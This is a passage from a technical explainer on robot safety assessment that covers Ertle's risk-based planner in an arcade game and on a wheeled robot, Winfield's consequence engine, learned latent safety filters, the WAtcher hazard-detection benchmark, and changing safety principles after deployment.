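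The measure remains useful because whether the risk is zero does not depend on how likely each action is. If the risk is zero for every number of actions up to $n$, no sequence of $n$ allowed actions reaches a hazard. This small worst-case check is particularly useful for a robot that learns by trial and error, since it shows where the robot can experiment. Adding a harmless action to a dangerous situation cannot reduce its risk to zero. The percentages can also rank situations reasonably well when the situations allow similar sets of actions, as the squares of a grid do.

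Even a zero accounts only for the actions on the list. Dropping the bowl is not an action the robot can choose, so the matrix omits it unless the designers add it as an event. The safety margin therefore protects better against bad decisions than against gripper slips.

A robot can also judge risk by the worst outcomes instead of the average. *Risk-aware motion planning in partially known environments* (Hawes, Barbosa and colleagues) estimates an unknown hazard, such as a gas or radiation leak, from noisy local measurements, then applies a measure such as the Conditional Value-at-Risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. If the designers choose the worst tenth, one fatal action gives a risk of 100% whether the robot has three equally likely actions or four, so adding the option to tilt the camera no longer changes the result. The value begins to fall only when the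 robot has more than ten equally likely actions.

### Planning in an arcade game

Ertle and colleagues tested the method in the arcade game Rocks'n'Diamonds. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid, may collect an emerald and leaves through an exit door. Three squares contain acid, and a monster moves back and forth. The only safety principle assigns a risk of 1 to sharing a square with acid or the monster.

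The planner gives every move a cost:

$$\text{cost}(S_i \to S_j) = 1 + \text{risk}(S_j)$$

Risk is expressed as a percentage, so one percentage point of risk counts as much as one extra step. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the lowest-weight route through a network, then picks the plan.

Without the monster and the emerald, the action space has 23 situations. The shortest route takes five steps and runs alongside the acid. On one of its squares, one of the three actions is fatal and another leads to a square where one action in four is fatal. With a margin of two, the risk there is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or 42%. Based on the risks in Ertle's diagram of the network, the short route has a penalty of about 129 points. The planner instead chose a nine-step detour with a penalty of 37 points, nine for the steps and about 28 for three situations with small risks.

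The monster and the emerald bring the action space to 816 situations and 1,662 operators. The results depend heavily on the safety margin.

| Safety margin | Emerald | Steps | Highest risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left behind | 18 | 0% | 18 |
| 1 | Collected | 30 | 0% | 30 |
| 2 | Left behind | 22 | 0% | 22 |
| 2 | Collected | 42 | 37.5% | 111 |

The steps in a plan include the monster's moves, which make up 25 of the 42 steps in the longest plan. The agent waits for the monster to reach the left corner before passing a rock in the middle, and waits for it to return there before fetching the emerald. The search found this timing without a rule about waiting.

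Ertle concludes that the detour is worthwhile only if the emerald is worth at least 111 − 22 = 89 points. This makes the trade-off between risk and benefit explicit, which is an advantage over a rule that forbids the area. However, with a margin of one, the same subtraction gives 30 − 18 = 12 points. The level, the monster and the emerald are the same in both cases, so most of the 89-point threshold comes from the designer's choice of $n$.

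The planner also counts some danger more than once. It adds the risks of two neighbouring situations in the last plan, 37.5% and about 31%, although both come from the same monster during the same few moves. If the agent follows the plan without error, the model predicts no accident. The 111 points are best read as a penalty for leaving little room for mistakes, not as an expected loss.

A fixed risk limit can prevent this kind of trade. With the limit of 0.1 from Ertle's robot experiment and a margin of two, the planner would reject even the nine-step detour in the simple game, because one situation along it has a risk of 11.1%. The agent would then never leave the starting point, because a ledge above it blocks any wider route past the acid.

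### Growth in computation

Adding one monster and one emerald made the action space about 35 times as large, because the network has a separate situation for each combination of the agent's position, the monster's position and the state of the emerald. A kitchen has many more things that can move independently. Ten objects with 20 possible places each have 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, arrangements, not counting which hotplates are on.

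The safety margin itself adds little computation. Nearly all of the 816 by 816 entries in $M$ are zero, so a program that multiplies the risks by $M$ twice and skips the zeros needs only a few thousand multiplications for each principle, compared with about 543 million to square the full table. Ertle is therefore right that risk assessment does not cause the explosion. He suggests planning only part of the space at a time, which is faster but misses any hazards in the parts left out. A program that drops unpromising branches should not use distance from the goal as its only criterion, since the hot plate may lie on a branch that this criterion would drop.

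### The demonstration on a grid

In 2012, Ertle and colleagues tried the approach on a small wheeled robot. An overhead camera read printed markers on the robot and on boxes that stood for a person, a coffee bowl, a power plug, a hotplate, a bottle of cleaning solvent and a gun. The markers replaced object recognition. A computer divided the floor into a grid of 15 by 10 squares, predicted the reachable situations, assessed them and made a new plan about once a second. The robot had no gripper, so the experimenter put the boxes on top of it.

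Each move lowered the score by 0.1, and reaching the goal raised it by 2, enough to offset 20 moves. Risk was on a scale from 0 to 1, so ten percentage points of risk lowered the score as much as one move, compared with ten moves in the arcade game. The planner could weigh risk this lightly because a separate limit ruled out any risk above 0.1.

With no hazards nearby, the robot drove straight to the goal, and when a person stood in the way, it went around them. When it carried the coffee bowl, it also had to avoid the power plug. The principle for liquids near high voltage gives a risk of $0.6 \times (1.2 - 0.2d)$ at a distance of $d$ squares, which is still 0.12 at five squares. On a floor only ten squares wide, a plug near the middle can block every route. The robot found no acceptable route in one scene, but it found one in another scene where the objects were in different positions.

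The robot also passed close to the person while carrying the solvent. The object list described the solvent as toxic, but none of the principles linked toxic substances to people.

If the planner finds no acceptable plan, the robot normally stays where it is. If the current risk is already above the limit, for example because someone has just moved a box, the robot may take the available action that leads to the lowest risk. Ertle showed this with a robot carrying a gun. The risk ranged from 0.98 at one square from a person to 0.64 at 18 squares, so every position was unacceptable, and the robot retreated to the corner farthest from the person. It could not put the gun down because the planner had only driving commands.

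Ertle warns that this retreat can get stuck in a local minimum, where every neighbouring square is worse even though a much safer one lies beyond them. The planner also used only people's current positions and did not predict where they would walk. It could respond to a person's movement only when it made its next plan.

The demonstration shows that perception, prediction, risk assessment and planning can work together on a moving robot. Ertle describes individual scenes but did not measure how often the robot missed a hazard or raised a false alarm.

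### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, developed a predictor that directly handles other moving objects. His consequence engine is a simulator inside the robot's control system. It contains models of the robot and its surroundings, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. *Experiments in artificial culture* describes a typical cycle, in which the engine simulates about 30 possible next actions, each 10 seconds ahead, and passes the results to the part of the controller that selects the action. The cycle repeats every half second.

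Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) tested the engine in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*. One small robot had to cross an arena 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide while five others, representing people looking at their phones, drove around in it. The researchers defined danger as another robot coming within 22 centimetres of the first. The engine scored each possible action for progress towards the far end and subtracted a very large penalty if the simulation predicted danger.

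For comparison, the robot also crossed without the engine, driving straight ahead and using infrared sensors with a range of a few centimetres to avoid obstacles. Each version made 54 runs with real robots and 88 in simulation. The table gives averages.

| | Real robots, no engine | Real robots, engine | Simulation, no engine | Simulation, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
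| Time to cross (seconds) | 19.6 | 31.6 | 25.3 | 35.8 |
| Distance (metres) | 1.93 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 2.45 |
| Internal simulations per step | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

Winfield's summary, *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (Robohub, 2018), rounds the improvement to a drop from about 20% to zero, but with real robots a small danger remained. The time in danger still fell greatly, from roughly five seconds per crossing to less than one, even though the crossings took longer.

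The conditions favoured the engine. An external motion capture system gave accurate positions for all the robots, and the engine had the code that controlled the other five. It would have no such code for people, and a robot's own camera would give less accurate positions. Blum and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and present the work as a proof of concept.

The comparison also put the simple robot at a disadvantage. Its sensors could not detect anything 22 centimetres away, so it could not have kept that distance even if programmed to. A fairer comparison would have used a robot that received the same motion capture data and steered away from anything within, say, 30 centimetres. The improvement may come partly from better sensing and partly from prediction, and the experiment does not separate the two. The experiment also measured closeness, not injury or impact. The simple robot's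 short-range avoidance prevented collisions, so the results do not show that the engine reduced them.

In 10% to 20% of the simulated runs, the imitation robots got stuck on walls or on each other, and Blum and colleagues left those runs out. The runs with real robots did not have this problem and are the better evidence.

### How far ahead to look

In a crowded corridor, almost any course eventually brings the robot too close to somebody. Blum and colleagues point out that a robot that simulated far enough ahead would find every action dangerous and be unable to choose a safe one. They therefore let the simulated time for each action vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action looked safe, the engine increased its simulated time by half for the next cycle. If it looked dangerous, the engine cut the time by a fifth and simulated the action again immediately.

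This rule keeps the robot moving, but it can also leave a predicted danger out of the repeated simulation. Suppose a 12-second simulation predicts an encounter after 11 seconds. The repeated simulation lasts 9.6 seconds and ends before the encounter, so the action now counts as safe. This is usually acceptable in the corridor, because the engine checks again half a second later and the robot can still turn away. The rule would work poorly for the bowl, because the robot may have left the kitchen by the time the plastic starts to burn.

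The penalty also does not help when every action is dangerous. It is the same for each action, so subtracting it does not change their order. The robot then chooses the one that makes the most progress towards its goal, just as it would with no danger present. Ertle's retreat rule handles this case better because it compares the sizes of the risks.

The engine also saves computing time by assuming that the robot keeps to one action throughout each simulation. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 30 actions of 10 seconds each in half a second. If the robot could choose again once during each simulation, there would be 30 × 30 = 900 sequences, which would take 15 seconds to simulate. Ertle's action space includes such changes of plan but has to keep its situations simple, whereas the engine predicts motion in detail and searches very few alternatives.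 The engine also ignores robots and destinations outside an area of attention, which is why it averaged only about nine simulations per step.

Prediction becomes harder when the other robots also predict. Two robots with consequence engines could both step aside, then both step back, and keep repeating this like two pedestrians on a pavement. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) discusses this case. Blum and colleagues expect small random differences in movement to break the deadlock, but only one robot in their experiment had a consequence engine.

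### Errors in the predicted future

Both approaches depend on accurate predictions. Blum and colleagues compared simulated paths with recorded ones and found that the error grew with the length of the simulation. Much of the error probably came from the motion capture system, whose coordinates were misaligned with the arena by about 3°. Over 1 metre of travel, this shifts the predicted position by about 5 centimetres, almost a quarter of the safety distance. Restarting the simulation every half second limits the effect of the error, because predictions become more accurate as two robots approach each other.

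Planning can make the errors worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose that ten actions all have a true risk of 0.10, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.02, so a planner that picks the action with the lowest estimate will underestimate its risk by about 0.08 on average, even though that action is no safer than the others. The same problem affects hand-written risk functions if their inputs are noisy. It is a reason to leave a margin below the risk limit, and a larger one when the planner compares many actions.

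Recent robots that learn their predictions from data also predict an action's result, score its risk and then decide. In *WAtcher* (2026), a learned controller proposes a short series of movements, and a video model generates images of the result. A separate component, Safe-Guard, scores the risk of each step and of the whole series from 0 to 1, using the current camera images, the generated images, the robot's state and the proposed movements. Safe-Guard is partly independent of the controller because it does not use the controller's internal features. But it does use the generated images, so if the video model shows a bowl landing on the counter when it would land on the stove, Safe-Guard may score the risk of the wrong outcome.

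## Learned world models as hazard detectors

Suppose a warehouse robot drives straight towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{2^2}{2\cdot 2} = 1 \text{ metre}$$

If a robot is driving toward a wall so fast that full braking from 0.8 metres away would leave it hitting the wall at about 0.9 m/s, then at that distance the collision is already unavoidable unless the robot can steer away. Yet it has touched nothing and still has free floor ahead. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) points out that a robot's speed, its orientation or a nearby moving object can make a collision unavoidable while the robot is still some distance away.

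Ertle's safety margin measures the average result of random actions. For the robot near the wall, it matters more whether any action can still avoid the hazard. Control engineers use reachability analysis to find the situations from which an accident is unavoidable. Since 2025, several groups have applied this analysis to latent world models, so that the robot learns both its predictions and its description of the hazard from data.

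### The best action and the worst moment

The central quantity is the value function $V$:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\, l(z),\; \max_{a} V(f(z,a)) \right\}$$

Here $z$ is the latent code of the present situation, $a$ is an action, and the learned dynamics $f$ predict the next code from both. The hazard score $l(z)$ is positive if the situation is safe and negative if it is already hazardous. The formula finds the highest value of the predicted next situation across all actions, then takes the lower of that value and the present score. Repeated at each step, this makes $V(z)$ the lowest score the robot will get on the best available course. If $V(z)$ is negative, even that course leads into the hazard.

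For the robot and the wall, let $l$ be the distance $d$ to the wall. The best action is to brake fully, which gives

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 1.5 metres and 2 m/s, $V$ is +0.5, so the robot can stop with half a metre to spare. At 0.8 metres, $l$ is still +0.8, but $V$ is −0.2 because the robot needs another 20 centimetres to stop. The minimum also reflects any hazard that the robot only passes through, which the formula for the safety margin can miss.

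A safety filter compares $V$ with a small threshold $\delta$ before each action:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{task} & \text{if } V(f(z,a_{task})) > \delta\\ \arg\max_a V(f(z,a)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The robot carries out the action proposed for its task if the predicted result keeps $V$ above the threshold. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest value. With $\delta = 0.1$, the warehouse robot would drive freely until it was about 1.1 metres from the wall and then brake.

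Engineers can calculate $V$ on a grid for a robot described by a few numbers, but a latent code may have hundreds. They therefore train a neural network to approximate $V$, by trial and error inside the world model's predictions. The training uses a slightly different equation:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,l(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\, l(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\right\}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, set just below 1, makes the repeated updates converge to a single solution but also shortens the lookahead. Suppose that $l$ is +1 until an unavoidable accident and −1 from then on. The value $k$ steps before the accident is then $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, this is positive when the accident is more than 34 steps away, or 2.3 seconds at 15 steps per second, so a filter with a threshold of zero would classify the situation as safe even though the accident is unavoidable. A higher threshold extends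 the lookahead but adds false alarms.

### A hazard score learned from labelled images

Like the premise of a safety principle, the hazard score determines whether a situation contains a hazard, but nobody writes down a condition such as "plastic near strong heat". The value function replaces the search through the action space.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced this kind of latent safety filter with an arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. A formula for "spilled" would be very hard to write, but a person can easily label a photograph of sweets on a table. Nakamura and colleagues trained $l$ on the codes of such images with the loss

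$$\text{mean}\,\max(0,\, m - l(z^{safe})) \;+\; \text{mean}\,\max(0,\, m + l(z^{unsafe}))$$

The loss is zero only if every safe image scores at least $m$ and every unsafe image scores at most $-m$. Images are labelled unsafe only once a spill has happened. But after the arm has yanked up the bottom of the bag, the sweets will fall out no matter how it moves next, so the value function has to turn negative before any sweets reach the table.

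In tests, the monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984 out of a possible 1, a measure that accounts for both missed hazards and false alarms. The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered controller trained by imitation. On the real arm, it corrected a person's steering before the sweets spilled, and it still worked with bags of other colours.

Unlike a safety principle, the learned classifier does not rate how severe a danger is, so a few spilled sweets and a house fire can get the same score. Engineers also need recordings of failures to train it, and these are harder to get for kitchen fires than for spilled sweets.

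The plastic bowl shows how much depends on the labels. If people label only images of melted plastic as unsafe, $V$ is still positive when the robot lets go of the bowl, because the robot has about half a minute to lift it off again. The filter would in theory step in later, when the robot was about to go too far away to return in time, but that requires accurate predictions over 30 seconds, far beyond the 2.3 seconds in the example above. If the designers instead labeled every image of plastic on a hot plate as unsafe, the filter would act before the robot let go, but only because they had thought of the hazard.

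### Predictions outside the training data

Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfectly computed value function $V$ would give an assurance only relative to the training data and the robot's own representation of the world. When training $V$ for a simulated car, they limited each imagined drive to 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from that data.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, showed how a world model can fail when it predicts outside its training data. A simulated car had to avoid two forbidden regions, but the training data contained no drives into one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the next image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions learns that entering the forbidden region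 leads to safety.

Their remedy is to train several extra networks to predict the next code, each from different starting parameters. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ where they had little. Seo and colleagues turn the disagreement into a number $u$, from which they remove the ordinary randomness that all the networks expect, and extend the hazard score:

$$\tilde l = \min\{\, l(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\,\}$$

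A situation now counts as hazardous if the classifier recognises a failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The constant $\kappa$ only sets the scale. Because the value function uses the extended score, the filter also steers the robot away from situations that lead unavoidably to unfamiliar ones. A real robot arm used this filter to play Jenga, where most of the ways the tower can fall never occur in training.

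They set $\epsilon$ with conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a threshold from examples held back from training. The threshold is chosen so that a new transition of a familiar kind falls below it with at least a set probability, such as 95%. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but not missed hazards, because the held-back examples are all familiar and cannot be used to estimate how often a dangerous, unfamiliar transition would fall below the threshold.

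### A humanoid and a blue bin

In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) ran this kind of filter on a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid robot that is 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kg. The filter changes only the commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and the robot's own controller moves the joints. The hazard score is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 metre, so no one had to label images. Li trained the value function in a simulated copy of the laboratory, then refined it with 157 recorded walks of the real robot.

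In ten arrangements of start, goal and bin, the unfiltered robot hit the bin every time. The table gives the share of successful walks, then the share with a collision.

| Sensors | Simulation training only | After real-world training | After real-world training, with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 20% / 80% | 40% / 50% | 50% / 40% |
| Laser scanner | 50% / 30% | 70% / 10% | 70% / 10% |
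| Both | 60% / 20% | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% |

Adding the world model made a difference only with the camera, and only in one walk in ten, which could be chance. Prediction may still matter, because the version without a world model already judges actions using a network that has learned their long-term consequences, and the world model added a forecast of just one step. The choice of sensor mattered far more, as expected, because the hazard score is a distance and the laser scanner measures distance directly.

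Differences of a few percentage points in the simulated results mean little, because the unfiltered robot's success rate (55%) and collision rate (49%) add up to more than 100%, even though a successful walk by definition has no collision. The real tests used only one type of obstacle, the blue bin that also appeared in the simulated training.

### Safe and unsafe situations with one code

No rule can separate two situations that have the same description. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how often this problem arises in learned codes. In the paper's simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze that contains one block at a random position. The encoder receives two camera images and the ball's position and speed. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or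 while braking afterwards.

Two images almost never produce exactly the same code, so Mootz and colleagues sort similar codes and similar actions into cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazardous ones, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \geq 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The overlap is the share of safe transitions that fall in the same cell as a hazardous one. To catch every hazard in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell that contains a hazardous transition, including all the safe transitions in it. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse without missing a hazard in the data.

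Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs. One uses the world model's own encoding, another adds the safety labels to the world model's training, and the third has a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Each filter uses a trained classifier, rather than cells, to score actions for danger, and refuses any action that scores at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, they took one hazardous action from each of 598 held-out episodes and used the eleventh-lowest score. The filter therefore misses ten of the 598, within the target of at most 2%.

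| Source of the code | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards from the block missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the one that used the world model's own code missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. Most hazards involved the walls, which never move, so good results on the walls kept the overall miss rate low. A filter can meet a limit on its average miss rate and still miss many hazards of one kind.

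A further test by Mootz and colleagues shows the cause directly. It used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The block was in the images, but the world model's code hardly changed when the block moved. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The separate encoder's filter distinguished the scenes correctly in 86% of pairs. This supports the concern of Ma and colleagues that training for prediction can discard the evidence a safety decision needs.

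The refusal rates are harder to interpret. A classifier that received the block's exact position from the simulator refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder, although it had all the relevant information. Some of the difference between designs must therefore come from how easily a small classifier can use each code. With the separate encoder, the ball hit a wall in 6% of episodes, compared with 1% with the world model's own code and 37% without any filter. Part of the separate encoder's higher success therefore came from allowing more risk at the walls. These results come from one maze and one world model, but the scene pairs are strong evidence that a code good enough for planning can omit a visible obstacle.

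### Correcting optimistic predictions

A world model's code may contain everything relevant while the model's predictions are still wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car whose world model had learned from 1,500 drives on a normal surface. They then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as the model expects. For the warehouse robot, the same increase, from 2 to 3 m/s, would lengthen the stopping distance from 1 metre to 2.25 metres, so a filter that relied on the old speed would start braking too late.

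The disagreement measure of Seo and colleagues did not reveal the problem because it was about the same inside the zone as outside. All the networks had learned the same normal surface and were wrong in the same way. ACoFi, another recent filter, compares the value function with its training target. Both came from the same faulty model, so they agreed for several steps while the car sped up.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the error of each prediction once the next camera image arrives, and use adaptive conformal inference to decide how cautious to be. The filter repeats these steps:

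1. The world model predicts the next code, $\hat z_t$.
2. After the robot has moved, the encoder computes the code $z_t$ from the new image. The prediction error is $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$.
3. The filter checks whether $e_t$ was larger than the radius $q_t$ it had allowed. It sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if so and to 0 if not.
4. It updates its error allowance with $\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$.
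5. It chooses a new radius large enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of the errors recorded so far.
6. For the next proposed action, it searches all codes within that radius of the predicted one and takes the lowest value of $V$. If this is at or below the threshold, the filter overrides the action.

Cao and Bansal used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. The first radius computed this way covers about 80% of past errors. If the next error falls outside it, $\alpha_t$ drops from 0.20 to 0.16 and the new radius covers about 84%. Each error inside the radius raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01, so four errors inside offset one outside, and in the long run about one error in five exceeds the radius. A fixed upper limit on the radius keeps the search from reaching codes that match no real scene. At the start, when the filter has few past errors, it uses this limit and is most cautious.

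In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time, whereas the car crashed with the older filters.

In the real-world test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws under three conditions with four filters, for a total of 480 runs. On throws like those in the training data, every filter rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, the new filter and the one from Seo and colleagues still worked well. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the older filters rescued only half as many throws as the new one.

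In a simulated task with timing errors, the filter of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures of all, but it often stopped the arm because it treated too many situations as unfamiliar. With the new filter, the arm completed more of the tasks. Which result is better depends on how much harm a failure would do. Some stalling may be justified if it prevents a toppled vase, but a robot that keeps stalling is of little use.

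The correction works only after an error has shown up in the code, so it comes too late if the first wrong prediction is the accident itself. It would probably not help with the missing block in the maze either, because neither the predicted nor the observed code contains the block, and the two would match until the ball hit it.

Cao and Bansal prove an upper limit on the fraction of steps in which the error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose at their settings. For the tomato test, it is $0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T$ for an episode of $T$ steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. In a ten-second episode of 150 steps, this allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 56% of steps. The theorem also assumes that the new episode resembles those used for calibration. Cao and Bansal say that the method gives no formal safety guarantee, so the evidence for it is experimental.

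### The WAtcher benchmark

In *WAtcher*, which has no value function, the Safe-Guard component scores only the proposed movements, with the help of generated images. It learned from 25,434 recordings, 7,392 of them labelled hazardous. A program produced most of these by disturbing successful movements in simulation and recording what went wrong.

The accompanying benchmark has 300 questions, 100 hazardous and 200 safe, from 18 tasks. Each question provides the current camera views, the robot's state and the proposed commands, and the task is to predict whether carrying out the commands would cause a hazardous event. For the general models, the prediction covered the next 0.96 seconds. In 101 cases, a safe and a hazardous question start from the same scene and differ only in the commands, so a model cannot answer both correctly from the scene alone.

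Ten general models were tested without examples. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hazards detected and the share of safe movements accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Hazards detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 94% | 5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 71% | 25% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 73% | 28% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73% | 33% | 70.0% |
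| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 52% | 13% | 69.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 65% | 30% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 49% | 14.5% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 16% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 7.5% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 8.5% | 63.3% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 2% | 3% | 49.5% |

The general models had particular trouble predicting where two arms would go from a list of joint angles. The knife questions all used the same cut and varied only the position of a person's hand. Seven of the ten models flagged nearly every cut as dangerous, whether or not it was, so they were evidently reacting to the knife rather than to the position of the hand.

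Safe-Guard had an advantage because it had trained on similar tasks and received the generated images. When GPT-6-Astra was also given those images, along with a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and three worked examples, its balanced accuracy rose to 81.0%. The gap almost closed on 200 recordings from tasks absent from Safe-Guard's training, where an earlier version of Safe-Guard scored 77.0% and GPT-6-Astra 74.4%. On these recordings, GPT-6-Astra found 43 of the 57 hazards and Safe-Guard found 36, but GPT-6-Astra raised false alarms on 27% of safe movements, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard. GPT-6-Astra was too slow to guard a moving arm, since the general models typically took 21 to 48 seconds per answer with these inputs, while Safe-Guard adds 32 milliseconds.

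The earlier version missed five hazards on the benchmark: a collision while shaking a bottle, a mug striking its rack, two movements that pushed joints to their limits, and a disturbed movement in which the robot touched itself. Three of its six false alarms were for harmless pushes of a plate.

Safe-Guard's misses on new kinds of hazard are more worrying. It found 61.3% of cases on average when tested on a kind left out of its training data. After training on objects released too early, it recognised only 44% of cases where objects slipped gradually from the gripper. Designers therefore still need to anticipate kinds of hazard, although they do not have to describe each one.

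The generated images are not very accurate. On a standard measure of visual difference, where zero is a perfect match, they scored 0.214 against the true outcome, compared with 0.236 for a copy of the current image. In validation tests, they still raised balanced accuracy from 84.9% with the current views alone to 89.7%. The true future images from the simulator raised it to 93.6%, so the generated images gave a little over half the benefit of perfect predictions. They helped most with falling and slipping objects, where the commands alone do not show what will happen.

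Safe-Guard also reduced hazardous events when it controlled whether the robot moved. In 400 simulated trials, the share with a hazardous event fell from 27.0% to 10.8%. On unseen tasks, it fell from 29.8% to 17.3%. In 60 staged dangers with a real arm, hazardous events fell from 43 to 6. The robot retreats after each refusal, so some of the reduction could have come from moving less. In a smaller simulated test, Safe-Guard lowered the hazardous share from 27.5% to 10.0%, while refusing movements at random at the same rate lowered it only to 25.0%.

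A horizon of about one second suits an arm that can stop quickly, but it would be too short for the warehouse robot. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall and proposes to continue at 2 m/s for 0.96 seconds. It would cover 1.92 metres and end 8 centimetres from the wall, too close to stop. A check on that movement alone would find no accident, but a value function would reject it. Slow hazards such as the plastic bowl would also produce no event within the second that Safe-Guard examines.

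### Guarantees when both parts are learned

If the dynamics and the hazard score are correct and the solution is exact, the sign of $V$ proves whether a situation has a safe way out. The proof holds only "under the assumed models" (Derajić). When $f$ and $l$ are both learned from data, it covers only codes and predicted codes. Applying the result to a real kitchen requires showing that the code retains the hazard, that the classifier recognises it, that the predictions are accurate and that the network approximates $V$ well. The experiments with the block, the teleporting car and the slippery zone each violate one of these conditions.

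Designers can build some guarantees into the structure of the network. Derajić uses the fact that $V$ can never be greater than $l$, and writes it as

$$V = l - c, \qquad c \geq 0$$

The program calculates $l$ as the distance to the detected obstacles, and the network learns only the correction $c$. Inside a detected obstacle $l$ is negative, so $V$ is negative too, and the filter never counts that position as safe, however badly the network has learned. This structure does not guarantee enough room to brake. For the robot 0.8 metres from the wall, the right correction is 1 metre. If the network returns 0.5, $V$ is +0.3 and the robot drives on and collides with the wall. The calculation also leaves out any obstacle that the sensors miss.

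Statistical guarantees need fewer assumptions about the network. Mootz and colleagues prove that their filter accepts a hazardous action with a probability of at most 2%, even if the classifier is poor, because a poor classifier only makes the filter reject more safe actions. The proof assumes that new hazards statistically resemble the calibration hazards. They calibrated the filter on random actions, whereas a planner proposes actions that serve its goal, and they leave planned actions for future work.

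The 2% also applies to each hazardous proposal, so the risk accumulates over a working day. If a robot's planner made 50 such proposals and the errors were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. A low error rate per proposal is therefore adequate only if the planner rarely proposes anything hazardous.

Finally, refusing an action protects the robot only if the substitute action is safe. In the maze, the substitute was to brake, and in all 2,500 cases that Mootz and colleagues checked, the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards. An arm holding a plastic bowl over a hot plate has no simple substitute, and a learned fallback would depend on the same predictions as the filter.

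## Changing the safety principles after deployment

A robot's first safety principles will be too strict in some places and incomplete in others. Refinement means changing these principles once the robot is in service. In 2010, Ertle and colleagues planned for engineers to write the basic principles beforehand, with refinement only under specific circumstances, such as a training phase or supervised learning. This section separates four kinds of change because they go wrong in different ways.

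| Change | Kitchen example | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a principle | The robot must keep toxic substances away from people | Block useful work |
| Adding an exception | Metal bowls may stand on a hot plate | Let a dangerous object through |
| Adjusting a risk function | The fire risk for plastic touching a hot plate falls from 0.184 to 0.09 | Hide a hazard if the new value is too low, or block work if it is too high |
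| Relabelling an object | The cooking plate loses the label "extreme heat" | Switch several principles on or off at once |

Lowering the risk value in a safety principle can have almost the same effect as deleting the principle. The risk limit in Ertle's robot experiment was 0.1, so a fire risk lowered to 0.09 would no longer stop the robot by itself. Changing an object's label can do more damage, because several principles may depend on the same label. In the same experiment, one principle covers plastic near extreme heat and another covers flammable substances near extreme heat. If someone removed the "extreme heat" label from the cooking plate, neither principle would apply to it.

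### An exception for metal bowls

The plastic-and-heat principle should not match a steel bowl in the first place. But suppose that the recognition system cannot reliably tell materials apart, so the designers have the robot count every bowl as plastic. A household then complains that the robot refuses to keep food warm in a steel bowl on the stove. The manufacturer adds an exception to the premise:

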